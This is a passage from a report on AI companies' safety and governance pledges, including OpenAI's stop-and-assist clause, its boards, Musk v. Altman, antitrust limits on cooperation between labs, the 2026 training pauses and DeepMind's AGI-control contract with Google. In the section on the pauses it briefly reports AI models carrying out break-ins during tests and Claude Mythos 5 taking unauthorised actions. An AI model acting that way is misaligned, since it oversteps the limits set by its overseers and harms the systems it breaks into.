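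Altman also promised in April to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". OpenAI could apply that promise to the clause by saying whether it still intends to honor the clause. Not For Private Gain asked in November 2025 how OpenAI would put the clause into practice. The group asked again in September 2026, noting that it had found little public indication of OpenAI's view. It suggested that the PBC's first annual report on its mission, then due soon, should confirm whether the commitment stands.

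### Who could sue

Suppose that a rival met every condition in the clause and OpenAI went on competing.

An attorney general would have the best chance of enforcing the pledge. California could sue under the memorandum, but it would have to persuade the court to accept the broad reading of paragraph 4. It would then have to prove that the rival was close to AGI, against a company that knows far more about the subject. The memorandum lets California charge the Foundation for outside experts only when they review the transactions listed in paragraph 19, such as a change of control. In a dispute about the charter, the state would probably have to pay for its own experts.

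Either state could also rely on charity law. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and to the public. If they failed to remove PBC directors who were undermining the mission, an attorney general could sue them. This route would not depend on the wording of paragraph 4. But courts usually give directors considerable latitude, and the state would have to show that continuing to compete was a breach of duty rather than a debatable judgement.

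The officials might also hesitate to enforce the clause. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and California's attorney general has promised to watch OpenAI closely. But California's memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy. Enforcing the clause would mean asking a court to make one of California's most valuable companies stop competing, possibly in favour of a company based elsewhere.

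The Foundation would not need to sue, at least at first, because it could replace the PBC's directors with people willing to honour the pledge. However, most of the Foundation's own directors also sit on the PBC's board.

A shareholder could try to argue that the PBC had neglected its public benefit purpose, but most shareholders would lose money if OpenAI kept the pledge, so they are more likely to act against directors who wanted to keep it. According to Not For Private Gain, the certificate lets a two-thirds vote of shareholders remove a PBC director, but shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted the 26% it held at the restructuring against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to succeed (66.7 ÷ 74). That percentage will fall if new share issues shrink the Foundation's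 stake.

A rival would have no contract under which to sue OpenAI. Paragraph 23 limits the memorandum's terms to its two parties, and the charter promises the rival only a "case-by-case" agreement that it and OpenAI have yet to negotiate. The rival could enforce that agreement once OpenAI had signed it, but could not use it to make OpenAI agree to help in the first place.

Members of the public would in practice have to ask the state to act, since the attorney general represents them.

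A donor might argue that a gift made for a stated purpose created a charitable trust, which the charity must respect. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried this argument in the most prominent attempt so far to enforce the organisation's founding promises.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves by turning a nonprofit into a commercial business. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. His claims did not include the stop-and-assist clause, but they raised the wider question of whether a nonprofit's founding promises can restrain what it later becomes.

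If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company.

The trial opened in federal court in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. The claim against Microsoft failed too, because it depended on the breach-of-trust claim (Piedmont Exedra, *The jury leaves us hanging*, 2026).

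Musk had three years to sue, and the two sides disagreed about when the alleged breach took place. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI argued that the time had run out, since Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. The judge had twice refused to end the case early on this ground because the facts were in dispute, and she left the question to the jury.

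The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. OpenAI's lawyer had argued that Musk's money came without conditions, so there was no charitable trust to enforce. The jurors also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees for a rival business, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported.

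Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). He warned of "a precedent to loot charities" in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The verdict sets no such precedent, because nobody ruled on whether any looting had occurred. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be hard to win. No ruling on an appeal is known as of December 2026.

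The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to enforce the 2018 pledge, mainly because of the time limit. A company can move away from a promise in several steps over many years, so a court may find that a plaintiff sued before anything decisive had happened or waited too long. The charter's vague trigger would make this worse, because OpenAI could argue in one case that no rival was close to AGI, and in a later case that the plaintiff should have recognised the signs years before. Time limits vary with the claim and who brings it, so an attorney general might fare better than Musk did.

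Musk would also struggle to claim that he donated because of the clause, since OpenAI published the charter in April 2018, after his direct donations had stopped.

But the lawsuit did make information public. Kolter gave his account of the delayed releases when he testified at the trial. Lawyers also obtained documents about directors' investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, which are relevant to how independent its boards are.

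### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation's power over the PBC depends on its directors' willingness to use it. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. California required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers, but each joined both boards. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten Foundation directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

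On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board but not the PBC's. That met the requirement and brought the number of Foundation-only directors to two out of eleven. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card*, which marked one year since the settlement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It calls the appointment last-minute, which seems harsh, since the deadline was still seven weeks away, but the board's makeup supports its wider complaint. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, removing PBC directors for ignoring the pledge would take six votes. Christiano and Kolter would need four more from the nine people who sit on both boards, who would be judging decisions they had taken part in.

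Directors who sit on both boards can, in principle, act differently in each role. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, although the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps provide it. The overlap may also help, because directors who sit on the PBC's board know more about the business they oversee. Not For Private Gain nevertheless doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two loyalties apart. Deciding whether to yield to a rival would be especially hard, since the mission might call for it while the PBC's investors stood to lose a great deal of money.

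The report card also criticizes directors' financial interests. It cites OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. It puts Altman's total stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. These interests give some of the people who would apply the clause a personal reason to keep OpenAI growing, though they don't prove that anyone made a decision for private gain.

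The report card's claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is only partly right. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had dropped the safety language from the mission statement in its latest tax filing. But the settlement leaves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including AGI's "safe development and distribution". Even Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, rated it compliant on this point. The report card has a stronger case when it questions whether a few part-time directors can supervise the safety of a company of OpenAI's size. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC.

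OpenAI mostly describes the Foundation's work as giving money away. In a March 2026 update, it expected the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in curing diseases, economic change, protection against AI's risks and community programmes. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so he may not have been describing all of its duties. But if he was speaking generally, he sees philanthropy as the main work of the body best placed to invoke the pledge.

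## The 2026 slowdown pledges and the antitrust obstacle to helping a rival

Even if OpenAI's directors wanted to honour the 2018 pledge, competition law might stop them. A promise not to compete with a rival is close to a textbook violation. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. A breach takes at least two parties, so a company that stops developing a product for its own reasons does not break section 1, but two companies that agree one of them will stop may well break it.

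US courts treat some agreements between competitors as automatically illegal, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A safety motive offers limited protection. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had already decided otherwise. OpenAI's reason for its pledge, that a race to AGI could leave too little time for precautions, is a similar argument.

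*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) analysed the pledge under Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's counterpart to section 1. The article prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It can apply to two American companies if their agreement affects trade in the EU. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and customers may also sue for damages, sometimes for more than the fine. An informal understanding counts as an agreement, and making one can breach the article even if the companies never act on it. Two laboratories that promised each other today to follow the stop-and-assist clause could therefore be liable years before either came close to AGI.

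### What OpenAI could lawfully do for a rival

The least risky way for OpenAI to act on the pledge is to halt alone. It could slow its research, move staff to safety work or put them on leave. Hua and Belfield conclude that none of this would fall under Article 101(1) if the decision was truly unilateral. The decision would no longer be unilateral if OpenAI discussed the timing or method with the rival that stood to gain.

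Public statements can also raise antitrust concerns. In a 2016 case about container shipping, the European Commission took the preliminary view that carriers had breached the article by announcing future price rises, even without direct contact between them. If OpenAI's competitors announced stop-and-assist clauses of their own, a regulator might similarly treat the announcements as a way of reaching an understanding. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to persuade competitors to copy the clause, even though it would do more good if every leading laboratory had one.

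Halting its own work would fulfil only half of OpenAI's pledge. The other half is to help the rival, which OpenAI planned to arrange through case-by-case agreements. Those agreements create a legal risk that halting alone avoids. An agreement that OpenAI will stop developing AGI while a rival continues looks like a restriction of output. If the rival offered something in return, such as a share of its profits, the deal would resemble paying a competitor to delay a product. EU law treats such payments as restrictive by nature, so a regulator need not prove that they had any effect.

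OpenAI's two-year sample trigger adds to the antitrust risk because it describes a late stage of development. Under Hua and Belfield's analysis, cooperation is most likely to be unlawful if both companies could have developed the technology independently, both were already near launch, and their remaining competitors are weak. Hua and Belfield recommend cooperating as early as possible and leaving enough competition in the market, but they acknowledge that the more competition remains, the less the agreement does to calm the race.

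Sharing research is easier to defend, at least if OpenAI does not also promise to stop competing. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 directs courts to judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the authorities of a venture can also limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University makes an economic case for leniency, on the grounds that a firm usually cannot capture all the benefits of a basic discovery because others gain from it too.

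The EU automatically exempts some joint research from its competition rules, but under the version Hua and Belfield examined, competitors improving an existing technology qualified only if their combined market share was 25% or less. Two leading AI companies might well exceed that. They could still seek an exemption under Article 101(3) by proving that their cooperation brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restrictions are indispensable, and that substantial competition remains. The companies would have to show that racing makes AI less safe, whereas competition authorities generally assume that rivalry improves products. Hua and Belfield suggest relying partly on cost savings, which are easier to measure. That may be sound legal advice, but it would mean defending a safety measure on grounds that have little to do with safety.

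A merger would provide the most help and remove the most competition. In the United States, the Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would combine two of the three companies with the strongest public models. But regulators would review it through an established process before it took effect. They could attach conditions, though they would have to accept that the merger's purpose was to reduce competition.

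Antitrust liability raises the cost of keeping a pledge. The company in the earlier example would lose $30 billion by keeping its promise and expects to lose $33 billion by breaking it. If it also expects to pay $4 billion in fines and damages for helping its rival, keeping the promise costs $34 billion, and a purely self-interested company breaks it. Even without a fine, uncertainty about the law may deter cooperation. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards", according to an article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security.

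### The pauses and the call for a waiver

After AI models carried out a series of break-ins during tests in summer 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the most advanced AI development if needed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Starting with an appeal to the government was legally cautious, since US law generally protects competitors who lobby the government together.

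In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Nolan links the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, while Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* emphasises the cyber risk from Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. Both reasons probably mattered. OpenAI also said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the rules it was applying at the time.

OpenAI did not wait for its main rival, Anthropic, which had said days earlier that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. But at the start of September Anthropic disclosed that it had itself paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in response to two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

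Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume, although both brought in METR, an independent evaluation group, to review what happened. OpenAI also introduced monitoring tools that alert staff to worrying model activity within 30 minutes and automatically trigger a pause if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. The rule is narrow, but its trigger is far more precise than anything in the 2018 charter. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

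On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He promised that, whatever other companies did, Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent access much like that of employees. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found.

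The wider slowdown depended on others. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reports that Amodei wanted coordination across the US industry and eventually an international pact. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety, and said that governments need only permit the discussions, not take part. Constantin points out that the EU has no equivalent waiver because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004.

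Within a day Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Two days later he said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that Lehane saw no need for a waiver and that US antitrust regulators were already signalling scepticism about granting one.

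Amodei and Lehane may both have been right, because "safety" can refer to very different discussions between competitors. Companies run a fairly small antitrust risk when they exchange test methods or warn each other about security flaws. Agreeing on how quickly each will train its next model is much closer to restricting output, and the kind of slowdown Amodei wanted would eventually require such an agreement.

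### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, and they want triple damages and an injunction. If the court lets them represent a class, that class could include people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Google's AI subscriptions.

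The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake.

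The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement is rather weak. Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's opinion, but the commitment he matched was to let evaluators in, which does not limit what OpenAI can build. Under US law, similar behavior by competitors is not enough to establish an agreement. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to plead facts that plausibly suggest one. Each company here had its own reasons to slow down after its own incidents. The confirmed talks are the plaintiffs' best evidence. If the case goes far enough for them to obtain records of those talks, any discussion of training schedules would help them considerably.

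Even if the suit fails, it could discourage cooperation. If a request for permission can become evidence of guilt, companies' lawyers may advise them not to ask for it. The lawyers may also advise executives to say less in public about slowing down, which would make any pledge harder for outsiders to check.

*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reported that the court had not certified a class by 3 October. No later ruling had come to light by early December. The plaintiffs stated in their complaint that no waiver existed, Congress had enacted no exemption and no agency had compelled the companies to slow down. No waiver or exemption is known to have followed.

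### From the Security Council to limits on superintelligence

Five days after the plaintiffs sued, Altman addressed the UN Security Council. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again. Section 1 does not cover a promise to act unilaterally, though Altman may not have chosen the word for that reason. He did not say what would make OpenAI slow down next time, but he proposed that no company should train a model unless it can make a strong case that the model will stay under human control. Because a company applying that standard to itself would be judging its own case, he also called for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance.

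In November, Amodei (2026) turned to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses five in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, including testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Legislation would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because if Congress set a speed limit, companies would not need to agree on one among themselves.

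OpenAI made its most ambitious proposal on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman wrote that AI laboratories should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve, and laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, also describes safeguards as a condition of each step up. OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

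Unlike that last statement, the limits depend on rivals, because laboratories would have to agree on them. The proposal goes further than Altman's line in April about collaborating with other AGI efforts, because it gives the collaboration a purpose and a rough trigger. But the trigger would be hard to apply, since measuring how much smarter a system is than people raises many of the same difficulties as deciding whether it is AGI.

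### Fulfilment or replacement

The 2026 measures differ from the 2018 clause in what sets them off and in what they cost the company.

| Measure | Trigger | Certifier | Obligation | Depends on rivals' conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, August | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible "critical" cyber risk | OpenAI | Pause some training; it lasted two weeks | No |
| Anthropic's pause, disclosed in September | Two incidents during testing | Anthropic | Pause training of unreleased models; it lasted several weeks | No |
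| Evaluator access, promised by Anthropic and matched by OpenAI | None | None needed; at Anthropic, evaluators may publish their findings | Give evaluators employee-like access | No |
| Amodei's proposed slowdown | Capabilities outpacing risk prevention | Not settled | Improve models more slowly | Yes |
| Altman's promise at the UN | Not specified | OpenAI | Slow down again | No |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, November | A model nearing an agreed threshold | Not settled | Prove safeguards before going further | Yes |
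| Stop-and-assist clause, 2018 | A suitable rival coming close to AGI first | OpenAI | Stop competing and assist the rival | Yes, on the rival's progress and values |

On the favourable reading, OpenAI and its rivals are carrying out the purpose of the clause. A pause gives laboratories time for precautions, even long before anyone agrees that AGI is near. The triggers for the two training pauses were also easier to verify, since a company can confirm that its systems have been broken into. OpenAI's pause probably had a commercial cost, because it came while Anthropic was still saying that it did not need one and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not accepting a fixed delay.

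On the less favourable reading, the companies have replaced a demanding promise with an easier one. A laboratory that pauses for two weeks keeps its staff, customers and competitive position, whereas the clause would make OpenAI give up that position and put its resources behind a rival. None of the 2026 measures requires a company to help a competitor build AGI, or determines which laboratory should go first when training resumes.

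Joint pledges also give every laboratory an excuse not to slow down. If each will do so only if the others do, one refusal can release them all. According to a Bloomberg report that Oreskovic cites, Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a pause but that it was unclear whether all the other laboratories would agree. Under the 2018 clause, by contrast, OpenAI would owe its help to a suitable rival even if that rival had promised nothing in return.

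Anthropic's preferred form of pacing could make the race closer. In an August post archived by The Code, Amodei wrote that this pacing would restrain the best models without constraining companies that are catching up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and works at half speed for a year while its closest rival continues at full speed. The leader makes six months' worth of progress and the rival makes twelve, so the lead disappears. Unlike the clause, Amodei's approach would keep both companies in the race. It would protect safety only if the rival also slowed once it caught up.

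There is a reasonable argument for giving smaller companies that room. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit that applied equally to everyone could lock in that advantage. Restraining only the most advanced models partly answers the objection, but the leading companies would still decide where the frontier lies unless an outsider measured it.

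The less favourable reading is more persuasive for the final stage of AGI development, which the clause was written for. The pauses were useful, but they show only that a company will stop briefly when its own models cause trouble, which is weak evidence that it would stop for good because a rival was ahead. Antitrust law also makes the shift towards joint pledges harder to justify as a practical compromise. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but a joint slowdown may need an exemption that nobody has granted.

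## DeepMind's agreement with Google over control of AGI

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, almost two years before OpenAI existed. DeepMind had tried to settle beforehand who would control any AGI it created. By one account, its founders obtained a contract that would put an ethics board, not Google, in control. Neither company has published the contract.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Google could supply the money and computing power this required, and it paid more than $600 million for DeepMind, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes Suleyman as the founder most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

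### The reported terms

The fullest account of the AGI term appeared in The Economist's magazine *1843* in 2019. According to 9to5Google's summary, *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates*, DeepMind and Google signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the sale. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI, "whenever it may be created". The magazine relied on an unnamed person familiar with the deal.

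Other terms of the sale have better support.

| Reported term | Basis |
|---|---|
| Google would have an ethics board for DeepMind's technology | Hassabis and Suleyman, speaking publicly |
| DeepMind's technology would have no military or intelligence uses | Hassabis, speaking publicly |
| Google could not take DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally | An unnamed person, in 1843 |
| The board would have sole control of any AGI | 1843's account of the unpublished contract |
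| The board would include all three founders | Rumour |

No public account defines AGI for the contract's purposes or identifies who would decide whether DeepMind had built it. Either the board or Google would have had a conflict of interest in making that decision.

"Sole control" is also ambiguous, since it could mean owning the code and the right to license it, or approving each use. Either way, the board would have needed Google's data centres to run the system. Unless the contract also obliged Google to supply computing power, the board could have stopped Google from using AGI but could not have done much with it on its own.

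In December 2016 Nature World News (2016) reported that outsiders still did not know who sat on the board, although Suleyman had said a year earlier that he wanted to publish the names. If the rumour about the founders was right, the board was partly a way for them to keep control of their invention after selling it. That would have limited Google's power, but the public would have had to rely on three people instead of a corporation. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and later joined Microsoft. There is no public information on whether a founder who left would keep a seat.

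The New York Times reported in 2023 that the ethics board met only once, in 2015. This may not have been the board described in the contract. To recognise AGI, a board would have to follow the research closely, and a single early meeting could not have prepared it for that, even if it might have had little else to do until AGI arrived.

### The attempt to leave Google

DeepMind's leaders spent several years seeking a more independent structure. Parmy Olson, who reported on the attempt for the Wall Street Journal in 2021 and later wrote the book *Supremacy*, described their plan in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *The Race for AI Supremacy*. They wanted DeepMind to become a "global interest corporation", run somewhat like a United Nations agency or a charity. An ethics board of eminent outsiders would govern it if it reached AGI. DeepMind approached Barack Obama and Al Gore, among others,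 and Olson said that some of the people approached agreed to serve.

This plan would have protected the founders' aims better than the 2014 contract. A separate company could own its research, employ its own staff and sue Google if Google broke an agreement. Under the contract, the board would control one asset inside a company that Google owned.

DeepMind had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind that nonprofit groups use, and it wanted outsiders to oversee its technology. Google had strong reasons to refuse. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google would have been giving up control of a laboratory that it had financed for years. The talks ended in late April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises Olson's report. DeepMind's work would instead be reviewed by an ethics board made up mostly of Google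 executives, whose careers depended on the company.

The attempt also casts some doubt on whether the 2014 contract gave the ethics board a firm legal basis for controlling AGI, as 1843's source said it did. If DeepMind's leaders had been confident of that, they would have had less reason to spend years trying to separate from Google. They may have had other aims, such as more say over the technology they already had, so this is only moderate evidence that they thought the contract too weak. The Wall Street Journal's report left open whether the 2014 board still existed.

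### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023, Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team, to form Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest effort to avoid falling behind in AI. In a message to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis, who would lead the new unit, said the change would help them build more capable systems "safely and responsibly". He told Mallaby a few months after ChatGPT's success that "this is wartime".

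The merger makes the reported trigger much harder to apply. In 2014, an AGI "created by DeepMind" would have come from a separate laboratory in London. The unit that now builds Google's Gemini models includes many former Brain researchers, who had no part in the 2014 deal. If that unit built AGI, Google could argue that the creator was not the DeepMind named in the contract. The founders could answer that Google DeepMind is the same business, renamed, and inherited DeepMind's obligations. The outcome would depend on the contract's definitions and any clause about successors.

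Neither Google nor DeepMind is known to have confirmed that the AGI term still applies, or to have announced its end. DeepMind's 2014 promise is therefore harder to verify than OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, whose text is public.

### Why the parent has the advantage

Google could have avoided the 2014 contract without breaking it, because a parent company decides whether its subsidiary will ever own an asset the subsidiary has promised to hand over. Google could have asked Google Brain to build AGI, moved DeepMind's best researchers to another team, or cut DeepMind's budget until a different part of Google was more likely to succeed. Each of these would have been an ordinary business decision, made years before any AGI existed.

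Google might also have been able to cancel the contract. A parent company appoints the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary, and those directors can usually agree to change the subsidiary's contracts. If the only parties were Google and DeepMind, Google controlled both sides once the sale closed. The founders would have been in a stronger position if they had signed in their own names with a right to refuse changes. But they had become Google employees, so enforcing the contract in court would have meant suing their employer.

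The longer such a pledge has to last, the more likely it is that a reorganisation will defeat it. If, purely for illustration, the chance of a parent reorganising its subsidiary in a way that defeats the pledge were 10% each year, the pledge would have about a 28% chance of surviving the 12 years from 2014 to 2026 (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). The parent need not be acting in bad faith. Google had a plausible commercial reason for the 2023 merger that was unrelated to who would control AGI.

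The founders could have reduced this risk by giving an independent trust some power over DeepMind's research from the start. The trust might have held the rights to the most advanced work, licensed them to Google, and had its own income to pay for lawyers and technical advisers. Google would probably have paid less for DeepMind on those terms. A promise about AGI alone was easier to give because AGI seemed remote. Futurism noted that even in 2019, some of 1843's anonymous sources doubted that DeepMind would ever build it.

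DeepMind's ethics board had to restrain Google, which owned the laboratory. OpenAI, by contrast, began with a nonprofit that controlled the business, and its terms with Microsoft reserved AGI for that nonprofit.

### What happened to the ban on military use

The ban on military and intelligence uses did not depend on AGI, so its history gives some idea of how Google treats its 2014 promises. Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis has described the ban as ruling out any use of DeepMind's technology by armed forces or intelligence agencies. In 2018 Google also published AI principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

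Google removed both prohibitions from its principles in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. He later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner says cannot be reconciled with the post. In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI. According to Turner, the agreement reportedly restricts the military even less than OpenAI's does.

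Turner concludes that Google DeepMind broke its founding promise. This is probably fair given what the public had been led to expect, but a breach of contract is harder to establish without the text. Google and DeepMind may have amended the term, or it may not have covered models that the merged unit built. In either case, the term would have given little protection by 2026. The founders might have fought Google harder over AGI, which mattered more to them than any other technology, but Google would still have owned DeepMind.

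### Internal review instead of a contract

Hassabis came to prefer influence inside Google to a legal restraint on it. Turner quotes him as telling his biographer that he had first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning that nobody would have to rely on anyone's goodwill. He then decided to work on "creating real trust" so that he could help decide safety issues as they arose.

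Google DeepMind has also set up internal bodies to review its work. It wrote in April 2025 that an AGI Safety Council led by Legg studied the risks of AGI and recommended precautions. The council worked with a Responsibility and Safety Council, which assessed projects against Google's AI principles. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* reports that an earlier body, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, oversaw its human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

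There is a good case for internal review, because reviewers can examine unreleased models and raise concerns while a project is still easy to change. They can also deal with problems that nobody foresaw in 2014, whereas the reported AGI term would have had no effect until AGI arrived. The AlphaFold release suggests that reviewers can affect an important decision.

But these bodies have much less power than the 2014 board reportedly had. The AGI Safety Council makes recommendations, and neither council is known to be able to overrule Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, or take control of a model from the company. Google can also rewrite the AI principles that reviewers use to assess projects. Before February 2025, reviewers could object to a weapons project because the principles prohibited it. Afterwards they would have had to argue more generally that it would cause harm. Google can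 also close a review body, as it did with an external advisory council a week after announcing it, following objections to some of the members.

Turner's attempt to influence the Pentagon agreement is a discouraging example of internal persuasion. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. More junior employees reviewed it first, but the senior staff never replied. Google signed the agreement a few weeks later, and Turner learned of it through a Signal group chat. This account comes from Turner, who resigned over the outcome, and Hassabis may have won concessions that Turner did not see. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several other employees have also said publicly that they resigned over the agreement.

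Hassabis's influence became less certain in August 2026, when he gave up the title of chief executive and became chair (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Employees saw a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026). Pichai, however, told staff in a memo that the change would let Hassabis concentrate on "actively shaping the future of AGI" (quoted in 9to5Google, 2026). Hassabis may still have considerable influence, but he no longer runs the unit that would build AGI, and Google can change his role again.

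A month earlier, Hassabis had called for oversight from outside the company. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a blog post about his proposal, describes a standards body within the US government, similar to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The proposed body would regularly update its tests for the most advanced models and address their vulnerabilities before and after release. Google could not reorganise the body or replace its members, but it would still own any AGI that the body judged safe enough.

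## The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

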